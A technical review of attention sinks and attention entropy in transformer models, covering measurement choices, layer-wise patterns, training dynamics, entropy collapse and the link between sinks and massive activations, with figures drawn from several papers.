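By column sum, the first token receives the most attention. By the mean over eligible queries, the third token does, and by a wide margin. With a threshold of 0.3, the first token is a sink at 0.45 but not at 0.27, and the only difference is whether the first row counts. (On a 64-token text, that row can raise the score by at most 1/64.)

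The sink rate is the share of heads whose score for a given token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, where $\alpha_j^{(l,h)}$ is token $j$'s score in one head,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_j^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\alpha_j^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

Gu and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0.3. They found no principled way to choose it, but wanted a value that was strict and not too sensitive to text length. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues use the same value in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) and report that their findings hold for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. Yang and Song also use 0.3, and count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads exceed it.

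A researcher must also decide which token to score, because scoring only the first position misses any sink elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports that other tokens begin to act as sinks around the depth where the BOS token's score is lowest. Scoring only BOS would show its decline but miss these new sinks. Kim and colleagues instead average attention across the heads of a layer and count every column with at least half the largest column's mass, up to eight columns. Binkowski and colleagues take the few largest scores in each head, wherever they occur. These rules can find sinks at any position, but they can also pick out informative tokens.

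A column sum also doesn't show whether the attention comes from many queries or only a few. Ogasa and Arase address this with an "incoming entropy", which measures how evenly the attention a token receives is spread over the queries that can attend to it. Their printed formula divides each weight by its row's total, so the values in a column don't sum to one. Dividing by the column's total gives the quantity they describe.

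### Text length and position

Li and colleagues, Ogasa and Arase, and Volodichev and colleagues divide row entropy by its maximum, which is $\log i$ at position $i$. This can create a trend that isn't in the raw entropy. If a head always attends evenly to eight tokens, its raw entropy stays at $\log 8$, but its normalized entropy falls from 0.5 at position 64 to 0.25 at position 4,096. Reporting both values makes this distortion visible.

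Li and colleagues also test two versions with a fixed maximum. One keeps only the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to sum to one, which ignores the long tail of small weights. The other keeps only the weights on the first 256 positions and rescales them in the same way. For a token at position 2,000, it includes the sink but leaves out all the nearby text.

Text length also affects sink scores. Kiya and colleagues warn that ordinary attention exceeds a fixed threshold more easily in short texts. A head with perfectly even attention gives the first token a score of 0.31 on nine tokens, which counts as a sink at the usual threshold, but 0.07 on 64 tokens. Gu and colleagues found that measured sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models at a fixed length of 64 tokens.

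Dividing by the number of eligible queries only partly corrects for the advantage of early tokens. It adjusts for the larger number of queries that can attend to them, but not for early queries dividing their attention among fewer tokens. Under even attention on 100 tokens, the first token still averages 0.052 per eligible query and the last 0.010. Ogasa and Arase remove the remaining difference by multiplying each weight by $i$, the number of tokens its query can attend to. Every token then scores 1 under even attention. In the four-token example, the first token's score falls to 0.73, which is less than an even share, while the third token's rises to 2.40.

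The correction makes the scores of the last few columns noisy, because each of those columns contains only a few rows and a single weight of 0.5 from the thousandth token becomes 500. A ranking of the largest scores could therefore pick out tokens near the end of the text by chance.

### BOS tokens and chat templates

Whether a text starts with a BOS token can decide whether a model appears to have sinks at all. Kiya and colleagues measured the first position's sink rate on 100 Wikipedia excerpts of 64 tokens:

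| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Swapping Mistral's BOS token with the token at position 16 gave a sink rate of 0.64 at position 16 and 0.17 at the first position. Most of the sink follows the BOS token in this model, while in the two Llama models the first position attracts attention whatever token is there. Comparing models is therefore misleading if the software adds a BOS token for only one of them.

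Some models have no BOS token. For Qwen3, Volodichev and colleagues use the first token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. They also skip padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch the same length. If the padding is on the left, the first column belongs to a filler token.

### Averaging over heads

If half of a model's heads give BOS a score of 0.9 and the rest give it 0, the average score is 0.45 and the sink rate is 50%. If every head gives BOS a score of 0.45, the average is the same but the sink rate is 100%. Reporting both the average score and the sink rate distinguishes the two models.

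Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model that sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, but 83% in one layer. They therefore report the worst layer alongside the average.

Averaging weights over heads before computing the entropy can inflate it, just as averaging over examples can. If one head attends only to BOS and another only to the current token, each has zero entropy, but their averaged weights have an entropy of one bit. Li and colleagues average the heads in each layer before computing the entropy.

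### Models with a learned sink slot

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head a learned score for an extra slot, which is included in the softmax alongside the real tokens' scores. The model then discards the slot's share without rescaling the other weights, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) puts the slot's share at 34% to 48% of all attention in gpt-oss-20b.

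The weights on the real tokens no longer sum to one, so applying the usual entropy formula to them doesn't give the entropy of a distribution. Suppose the slot gets 0.4 of the attention and three real tokens get 0.2 each. The formula gives 0.97 nats for the real tokens alone. Counting the slot as a fourth token gives 1.33 nats, which measures how the head's attention is spread over all the options, including attending to nothing. Rescaling the real tokens' weights to sum to one gives 1.10 nats, which measures only how attention is divided among the real tokens.

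Rescaling can also change whether a token counts as a sink. If the slot takes 40% of attention and the first token takes 20%, rescaling raises the first token's score from 0.2 to 0.33, which moves it above the usual threshold. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports the first token's attention as a share of the attention on real tokens, but the slot's attention as a share of all attention, so the two percentages can't be added.

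The first token's score is still useful when a model has the slot. In a test reported in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the slot took most of the sink-like attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Averaging over all heads would hide this difference.

GPT-OSS also alternates between layers with full attention and layers where tokens attend only to nearby text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its BOS score rises and falls from layer to layer. They suggest that this alternation is the cause, since most queries in a local layer can't attend to BOS. Dividing a token's column sum by the number of queries that can attend to it distinguishes heads that give BOS little attention from heads that can't attend to it. The maximum entropy needs a similar correction, with the number of tokens the query can attend to in place of $i$.

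### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Attention weights leave out the length of the value vectors, so in 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the two together. As Ogasa and Arase recount, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ has size

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the token's vector as it enters the attention step. $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ turns that value vector into what the head adds to the residual stream. Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent tokens often receive large weights but have small transformed vectors, so they contribute less than their weights suggest.

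In the last row of the four-token head above, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. If the third token's transformed vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the contributions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.2, so the token with 60% of the attention contributes least.

Attention sinks often have short value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B were much shorter than the average for other tokens. Binkowski and colleagues reserve the term "computationally active" for sinks with large value vectors, which can dominate a head's output at many positions.

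Ogasa and Arase tried both raw and norm-weighted attention in a hallucination detector. Norm weighting raised the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries. It lowered the score from 56.3 to 55.6 on question answering and made almost no difference on descriptions of structured data. Raw weights evidently carry some information about errors even where they overstate a token's direct effect.

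Norm-weighted rows don't sum to one, so the column sums don't add up to $n$, and the rows must be rescaled before computing entropy. The norm also doesn't capture direction. Two tokens with equal weights and opposite vectors each appear to contribute a lot, but their contributions cancel out. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) therefore also measures how the direction of a head's output changes when the sink's contribution is removed. It found that the sink's contribution is smaller than those of other tokens and points in a distinct direction.

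## How do the two change across layers and heads?

In most language models researchers have measured, attention is broad in the first few layers and then narrows abruptly, at about the depth where the BOS token begins to dominate the column sums. In the last layers BOS receives less attention, but attention stays narrow because many heads focus on the current or previous token. This pattern develops during training and has exceptions. Heads in the same layer can also behave very differently.

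### From the first layer to the last

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the BOS sink rate, the share of heads with a BOS sink score of at least 0.3, through the layers of six models: Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B. On the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the rate rose sharply towards one, typically within the first six layers. Code, web prose and other mathematics questions gave very similar curves.

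The average mixing score was between 0.7 and 0.75 in the earliest layers, then dropped by about half, to between 0.3 and 0.4. The share of heads with a column concentration above 0.3 rose much as the sink rate did.

The paper's formula for the mixing score is a plain average of row entropies, with no mention of normalisation. In nats, however, a score of 0.7 would mean an even spread over only two tokens, which is not broad mixing, so the researchers probably divided by the logarithm of the text length, as they do for column concentration. On a 1,000-token text, a normalised score of 0.7 would mean an even spread over 126 tokens, and 0.35 would mean one over 11. A causal head with perfectly even attention would score 0.86 at that length, so the early layers would be close to the maximum.

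In a given model, the change comes at the same layer whatever the text, for example at layer 5 in Pythia-410M. At about the same depth, the BOS token's vector develops extremely large values in a few coordinates, called a massive activation, and becomes thousands of times longer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the attention change and the massive activation also coincide in Llama-2-7B. Across the six models, jumps in the length of the BOS vector had an average correlation of 0.58 with jumps in the sink rate one layer later. The correlation varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.25. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation from Llama-3-8B, the sink disappeared too.

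Researchers found more identity heads and previous-token heads in roughly the last 15% of layers. Both types of head have low row entropy and no dominant column, so the mixing score stays low while attention to BOS declines.

Head counts in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) suggest that this late shift is only partial. Xu classified every head in three models, including Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which both have 16 layers. In the last layer of Pythia 1B, 5 of 8 heads were still BOS heads, compared with all 8 in layer 4 (counting from zero). In OLMo 1B, at least 14 of 16 heads were BOS heads in every layer from 2 to 14, and 7 of 16 were in the last layer. Xu's criterion is lenient, because a head counts as a BOS head if BOS gets 30 times the baseline attention, and at the end of a 256-token test sequence that is only about a tenth of the total.

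### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the profile as three phases of computation. In the first 20% of layers, heads mix information broadly across the context. From 20% to 85% of the depth, heads attend mostly to BOS. Its value vector is close to zero, so these heads add little to each token's representation, and mixing largely stops. In the remaining layers, heads move information between specific positions, and the model refines its representations for predicting the next word. The boundaries are approximate, and in some models the first phase lasts only one layer.

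They call the middle phase compression because the token vectors in those layers, taken together, vary almost entirely along one direction. They measure this with a different entropy, computed from the singular values of the matrix of token vectors rather than from attention weights. A massive activation lowers this entropy. If the BOS vector is 1,000 times longer than each of 100 other vectors, it accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length, so its direction dominates. The entropy can therefore collapse without any change in the other tokens' vectors, and a low value doesn't show that the model has discarded information about the text.

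In the final phase, the other tokens' vectors grow, so the BOS vector goes from more than 1,000 times their length to less than 10 times.

Tests of what each layer is useful for fit the account fairly well. Simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the depth. Next-word predictions made directly from a layer's vectors improved from a perplexity above 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the larger models started to rise at 40–60% of the depth, well before refinement is supposed to start. The researchers suggest that the feed-forward networks need several layers to process the compressed signal, but they don't test this.

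They also examined how much the profile depends on the text by taking 20,000 educational web pages and comparing those with the strongest BOS sinks to those with the weakest. In Pythia-410M, the two groups had almost the same mixing scores in the early layers, but their sink scores diverged in the middle and last layers. Bloom-1.7B and Qwen2-7B gave similar results.

The texts were chosen by sink strength, so some difference in their sink scores was inevitable. The more informative results are where the difference appears and how little early mixing changes with it. The paper attributes sink strength to prompt complexity, but sorting texts by sink score doesn't measure their complexity.

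### Models that depart from the pattern

Bloom-1.7B returns to broader attention in its last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to its position encoding. The other five models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position and make it easy for a head to pick out, say, the previous token. Bloom uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

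Mixing doesn't always return in models without rotary embeddings, however. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured attention entropy in OPT-1.3B, which instead learns a vector for each position. Its entropy fell steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23, with no recovery at the end.

Gemma-7B produces the same imbalance between BOS and the other tokens by shrinking the other tokens' vectors instead of enlarging the BOS vector. All its token vectors start out very long. It has identity heads in its early layers as well as its late ones.

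In LLaMA-3.2-1B, entropy rises a second time near the middle of the network. Dangal and Shakya found a minimum of 0.91 nats at layer 3 and a peak of 2.25 at layer 8. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in LLaMA-1B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Entropy was highest in layer 1, low in layers 2 and 3, high again in layers 7 to 10, and low in layers 13, 14 and 16.

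A rise in entropy in the middle of the network can still fit the three-phase account, because attention there is broader than in the surrounding layers but far from even. Dangal and Shakya used texts of up to 512 tokens, and at that length 2.25 nats is 36% of the maximum. This is within the 30–40% range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report for the narrow layers.

The number of layers and heads may help determine how entropy varies across them. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) mapped the entropy of every head in two Qwen3 models that differ in size but have the same number of layers and heads. The two maps were very similar, while LLaMA-3.2-1B's looked different. Models from one family also tend to share training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

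### Heads in the same layer

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted every head's BOS sink score against its column concentration. Heads with high BOS scores all had high concentration, as they must. The Pythia-410M head whose sink is another token was an outlier.

In their plot of the sink-versus-identity index, most early heads gave little attention to either BOS or the diagonal. Deeper in the network, many heads were closer to pure BOS sinks, but the middle and late layers also contained identity heads and heads that split their attention between BOS and the current token. In LLaMA-1B, the layer with the highest entropy also scored very high on an index of how unevenly its heads behave.

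The scores of strong sink heads are also more stable as texts get longer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that BOS sink scores fell with length in all heads, but less steeply in heads with high scores.

Some heads put most of their attention on BOS for one text but not for another. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found that several of GPT-2's induction heads put 79% to 97% of their attention on BOS for ordinary text. On sequences of random tokens that repeated once, induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching position during the second copy. A high BOS score on ordinary text therefore doesn't mean that a head has no function.

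Li also found that two heads with identical row entropies can move information in very different ways. For each head, he shuffled the weights within each row among the tokens that row could attend to, which preserves every row's entropy exactly but scatters the columns. He then measured how much differences between tokens can temporarily grow when the attention matrix is applied repeatedly. Growth was significantly lower in the real head than in its shuffled versions for 125 of GPT-2's 144 heads, 330 of Pythia-410M's 384 and 1,021 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024. Previous-token heads tended to allow more growth relative to their shuffled versions.

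### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, used BOS mass (the BOS sink score) and mean row entropy to classify every head in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Heads with a BOS mass above 0.5 counted as BOS sinks, and those above 0.95 as dead. By these criteria, between 31% and 44% of heads had collapsed.

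BLOOM-1b7, the model that returned to broader attention in its last layers, has 384 heads. Schallon classified 242 as healthy, 136 as BOS sinks, 3 as dead and 3 as having low entropy for other reasons. Most heads had a BOS mass either near zero or above 0.8, so the exact threshold matters little for the totals. Some heads lie between these groups, such as head 5 in each of the layers Schallon later retrained, where BOS mass ranged from 0.17 to 0.67.

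The collapsed heads were mostly in the upper half of each layer's numbering, from 9 to 15 in the 16-head models. ALiBi sets its distance penalty by head number, so Schallon blames the penalty and states that it is steepest in these heads. The paper's own formula and table show the opposite. With $H$ heads per layer, head $h$ has the slope

$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

With 16 heads, the penalty per token of distance is 0.71 in head 0 and 0.0039 in head 15. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 in head 0, 4.4 in head 8 and 0.39 in head 15. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a penalty of 0.39 multiplies a token's unnormalized weight by 0.68, while a penalty of 70.7 reduces it practically to zero.

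The heads that collapse are therefore the ones with the weakest distance penalties. A more plausible explanation is that steep penalties soon put BOS too far away for a head to use as a sink, while weak penalties do not. The position encoding would then explain which heads can use BOS as a sink, but not why they do.

Schallon next tried to repair the collapsed heads in BLOOM-1b7. He replaced their query, key and value weights with random ones, set their output weights to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first, and trained only these heads. The first round treated 108 heads and raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 341. The second treated the 39 heads that were still collapsed and raised the number to 379. Training the collapsed heads without first randomising their weights revived none of them in 15 passes through the data.

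| BLOOM-1b7 | Healthy heads | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on 12 held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 242 | 16.99 | 21.45 |
| After first round | 341 | 15.13 | 27.52 |
| After second round | 379 | 15.10 | 28.76 |

The repaired model predicted its new training text better but the held-out prompts worse. Schallon attributes this to the specialised training text, which contained HTML, code and philosophy. To check, he repeated the first round with ordinary web pages from the C4 collection. All 108 heads recovered again. Perplexity on 50 other C4 texts improved from 32.42 to 29.30, but perplexity on the 12 prompts was 29.59, still worse than the original model's.

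The experiment shows that a collapsed head can learn to attend elsewhere, but the gain on C4 could come from the additional training on similar text, so it's unclear whether this helps the model. In a single run, Schallon also randomised 14 healthy heads along with collapsed ones, and training perplexity briefly fell to 12.70 before the model began to overfit.

Changing some heads also altered others that received no training. After the first round, BOS mass had changed by more than 0.05 in 76 of about 200 untouched heads. Two healthy heads in the last layer became BOS sinks. A head's column sums depend on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so they can change even when its own weights don't.

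### When sinks appear during training

Before training, attention is nearly even and no head has a strong sink. Gu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter Llama-style model and saw sinks emerge between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens. With a lower learning rate, the sinks appeared later and were weaker.

Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, also affected the final sink rate. The rate was 15% with no decay, 18% at a decay of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. It fell to 6% at 2.0, where the model also predicted text noticeably worse.

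Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks, massive activations and compression all appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They tested nine checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on a single mathematics problem. The first two checkpoints were from steps 1 and 1,000, so sinks could have appeared at any point between them.

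Xu's counts for Pythia 1B place the start between steps 512 and 3,000 and show how much growth comes later.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Layers 0–3 | Layer 4 | Layers 5–8 | Layers 9–12 | Layers 13–15 | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 2 of 24 | 11% |
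| 10,000 | 21 billion | 0 of 32 | 7 of 8 | 11 of 32 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 24 | 30% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0 of 32 | 8 of 8 | 27 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 24 | 58% |

BOS heads first appear in the middle and later layers, and none ever form in layers 0 to 3. Kim and colleagues also saw attention to the first token rise sharply in the middle-to-late layers when they trained a model with Pythia-410M's architecture.

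Sinks can also appear suddenly. In OLMo 1B, BOS heads made up 7% of all heads after 117 billion tokens and 70% at Xu's next checkpoint, after 264 billion. OLMoE was trained on the same text collection but sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward networks. Its share of BOS heads rose more gradually, from 3.5% after 20 billion tokens to 42% after 104 billion and 76% at the end. The training text alone therefore doesn't determine how sinks develop.

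In all three models, layers 0 and 1 had no BOS heads at any checkpoint. Xu calls this an architectural property rather than a learned one. The other layers also start training without BOS heads, so the first two may never learn to form them.

Once a head became a BOS head, it stayed one at every later checkpoint in all three models. Induction heads were less stable. Of the heads in either the early or the final induction group, only about a third were in both, and some that dropped out became attention sinks.

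### Entropy collapse

Entropy falls during normal training as sinks grow. In the more extreme case of entropy collapse, nearly every row of the attention matrix has almost all its weight on one token, the average entropy approaches zero, and training often becomes unstable.

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trace the collapse to the softmax. It exponentiates the attention scores, so when their variance grows, the largest score takes a rapidly growing share of the weight. For $N$ independent scores with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the expected entropy is approximately

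$$H \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{2N}\,\sigma^2$$

To test larger variances, Hong and Lee simulated one query attending to 200 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 5.3 nats. With standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the softmax gave entropies of 4.9, 3.7, 2.3 and 0.012. They also tested a ReLU kernel, which sets the negative entries of the query and key to zero before taking their dot product and doesn't exponentiate the result. Its entropy stayed at about 5.0 for all four standard deviations.

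They then compared several types of attention in a small model made only of attention layers, trained on a simple regression task with learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. Learning-rate sensitivity is how far the final loss is above the best achievable loss, averaged over the learning rates. Lower sensitivity means more stable training.

| Type of attention | How it differs from the standard softmax | Learning-rate sensitivity |
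|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 2.30 |
| Window softmax | Attends only to nearby tokens | 2.20 |
| σReparam | Limits the growth of the query and key weights | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | Replaces the exponential with a sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | Replaces the exponential with another smooth kernel | 1.95 |
| QK-LayerNorm | Normalises queries and keys before the dot product | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | Replaces the exponential with a ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

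In the small model, both softmax versions collapsed to zero entropy early in training, and the gradients exploded at the same step. This model omits the usual division of scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which makes large scores more likely. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with softmax on 768-token texts, its entropy fell progressively, its gradients grew and its loss eventually diverged. QK-LayerNorm and the ReLU kernel kept both entropy and gradients steadier.

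Hong and Lee explain the link to gradients through the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For $N$ tokens, the norm is 1 when every row spreads its weight evenly and $\sqrt{N}$ (about 28 for 768 tokens) when every row puts all its weight on one token. The norm is part of an upper bound on how much the layer's output can change when its input changes. A larger bound allows large gradients but doesn't guarantee them.

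The norm depends only on how concentrated each row is. A perfect BOS sink and an identity head both reach $\sqrt{N}$, although their column sums are completely different. Hong and Lee first use "attention sink" as another name for entropy collapse, but later distinguish the two as row-wise and column-wise measures. The distinction matters because a dominant column alone is not a sign of unstable training. Models such as Llama-3-8B have strong sinks in most layers and still trained successfully.

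### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so perfectly even attention would give every image patch a column sum of exactly one, and any large column sum must have another cause. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) finds that a few columns receive high scores from many queries, especially in deeper layers. According to Su and colleagues, these columns often belong to uniform background or other uninformative parts of the image.

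The blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares the largest column sum with the median in each layer. If one token in an image of 257 tokens receives half of all attention and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the ratio of the two sums is 256.

| Model | What it does | Largest ratio | Where the sinks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Learns from unlabelled images | 292 | Four patches in the top-left corner |
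| CLIP | Matches images with captions | 110 | A special summary token, and other patches in the middle layers |
| SigLIP | Matches images with captions | 353 | Four patches in the bottom-left corner |
| DiT | Generates images from noise | 3.7 | Weak and temporary, in the middle layers |

In DINOv2, attention builds up on the corner patches for eight layers and stays there to the end, unlike in language models, where attention to the sink weakens in the last layers. Swapping the position vectors of corner and central patches moved the sinks to the centre. The average attention received fell from 80.3 to 1.7 for the corner patches and rose from 1.0 to 79.8 for the central patches. These sinks therefore depend on learned position vectors, although DINOv2 has no mask that favours any position.

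Image generators also differ from one another. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a clear concentration of attention in the middle layers of a text-to-image model. In layer 12, one token received about 10% of all attention, and row entropy was lowest, between 4.0 and 4.5. As in language models, the layers with the most concentrated columns had the lowest row entropy. The concentration was strongest in the early steps of generation, when the image was still mostly noise, and faded later.

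## Why do a few tokens collect most of the attention?

A token that collects most of the attention is called an attention sink. In well-studied models such as Llama-2-7B, softmax forces each token's attention weights to sum to 1. An early layer gives one token a massive activation, and normalisation turns that token's vector into a nearly constant key that many queries match. The token's value vector is small, so the attention it receives has little effect on the layer's output. Researchers disagree about whether the massive activation is necessary and what purpose a sink serves.

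### How a sink forms

The softmax makes the attention weights in each row sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. In that case, it can spread the weight evenly, keep it on the current token, or send it to one fixed token. The softmax doesn't determine which of these the head does, and only the last produces both low row entropy and one very large column sum.

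The first token is a convenient default because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is always the same linear function of its own vector, whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how one or two early blocks turn this into a massive activation. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward network in the second layer does most of the work. For a few output coordinates $k$, it behaves approximately like

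$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $h$ is the token's normalised vector of $d$ numbers, $s$ is a direction that these coordinates share, $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 324 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.05. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them at later positions, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and so resemble a first token.

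This step comes after the layer's attention, so it leaves that layer's row entropies and column sums unchanged. They change in the next attention step, which normalises each vector before computing queries and keys:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

For example, normalising (1000, 1, −1, 2) gives about (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004), and normalising (3000, −2, 1, 1) gives about (2, −0.001, 0.001, 0.001), so two very different vectors become almost identical. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* measured the first token's largest coordinate after normalisation at 1.26 and the average magnitude of its other coordinates at 0.0048. The key matrix therefore produces nearly the same key whatever the first token is, and a head can learn queries that point towards that key.

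Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama-3-8B is shorter than other keys. Its high scores come from the small angle between this key and most queries. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) relays a different explanation, in which massive activations carry over into the key and inflate the dot product. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the first token's short key, since normalisation limits the size of the token's vector before the head computes the key.

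The table shows how a key that matches every query affects attention entropy and column sums in a 100-token text. It assumes that every query scores the first token higher than the others by a fixed amount and scores the others equally.

| Score advantage | Last token's weight on the first | Last token's row entropy (nats) | First token's column sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 4.53 | 20.3 |
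| 4 | 0.36 | 3.61 | 57.2 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 89.4 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 98.4 |

The column sum responds sooner. An advantage of 2 almost quadruples it but lowers the last token's entropy by only about 2%.

The small value vector keeps the update small, but it affects neither attention entropy nor column sums. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In the example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere, although row entropy is low in both cases.

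### Removing the massive activation from Llama-3-8B

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether a trained model's sink depends on the massive activation. In the first layer of Llama-3-8B, they removed only what the feed-forward network adds to the BOS token's vector:

$$x_{\text{BOS}} \leftarrow x_{\text{BOS}} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

The BOS sink rate in this model is normally between 0.85 and 1.0. After the removal, it was 0 at every depth. The BOS vector, normally at least 100 times as long as other tokens' vectors, stayed within twice their length.

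This is strong evidence that Llama-3-8B, as trained, needs the massive activation for its BOS sink. It doesn't show where the attention went. The attention in each row could have spread over more tokens, or another token could have become the sink. Measuring row entropy and column concentration after the removal would distinguish these cases.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report several exceptions and limits:

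- In some models, sinks persist even after the removal has eliminated the compression of the token vectors.
- Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B develop massive activations in several stages. Removing one stage reduces compression only partly, so the researchers removed the feed-forward output at layers 0 and 5–7 in Pythia and at layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2.
- When they capped the largest activation in Pythia-410M at lower and lower values, sinks generally weakened, but less predictably than compression did.
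- In Gemma 7B, the BOS vector doesn't need to grow, because the other tokens' vectors shrink instead.
- GPT-OSS still has BOS sinks although each head has a learned sink slot. The researchers suggest that the slot can't supply a fixed bias because it has no value vector, so the model continues to use BOS for this.

They also warn that models with ALiBi, sparse attention or no BOS token may behave differently.

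### Do massive activations cause sinks or only accompany them?

In *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, Sun and colleagues argue that the two usually occur together because of a design choice. Most language models use pre-norm, which normalises a vector before each block but adds the block's output to the residual stream without normalising it, so extreme values can build up. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time.

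| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, a bounded function, instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
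| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Reducing the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 barely changed the sink rate. In the last row, the largest activation was ten times the standard value, but sinks were much rarer.

The size of each head mattered far more. Raising the key length from 8 to 128 increased the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0%. With total capacity held constant, 512 heads of length 8 had a sink rate of 11.0%, compared with 46.0% for 32 heads of length 128. Sun and colleagues suggest that longer keys make the sink's key easier to separate from the others.

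Other experiments also separate attention sinks from massive activations. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a modified softmax that lets a row sum to less than one removes the sink but leaves the massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors suppressed massive activations while sinks remained. That test was based on the idea that sinks may cause massive activations, rather than the reverse, as is usually assumed. A token that many later tokens attend to also collects their gradients during training, and this could drive its activations to extreme values.

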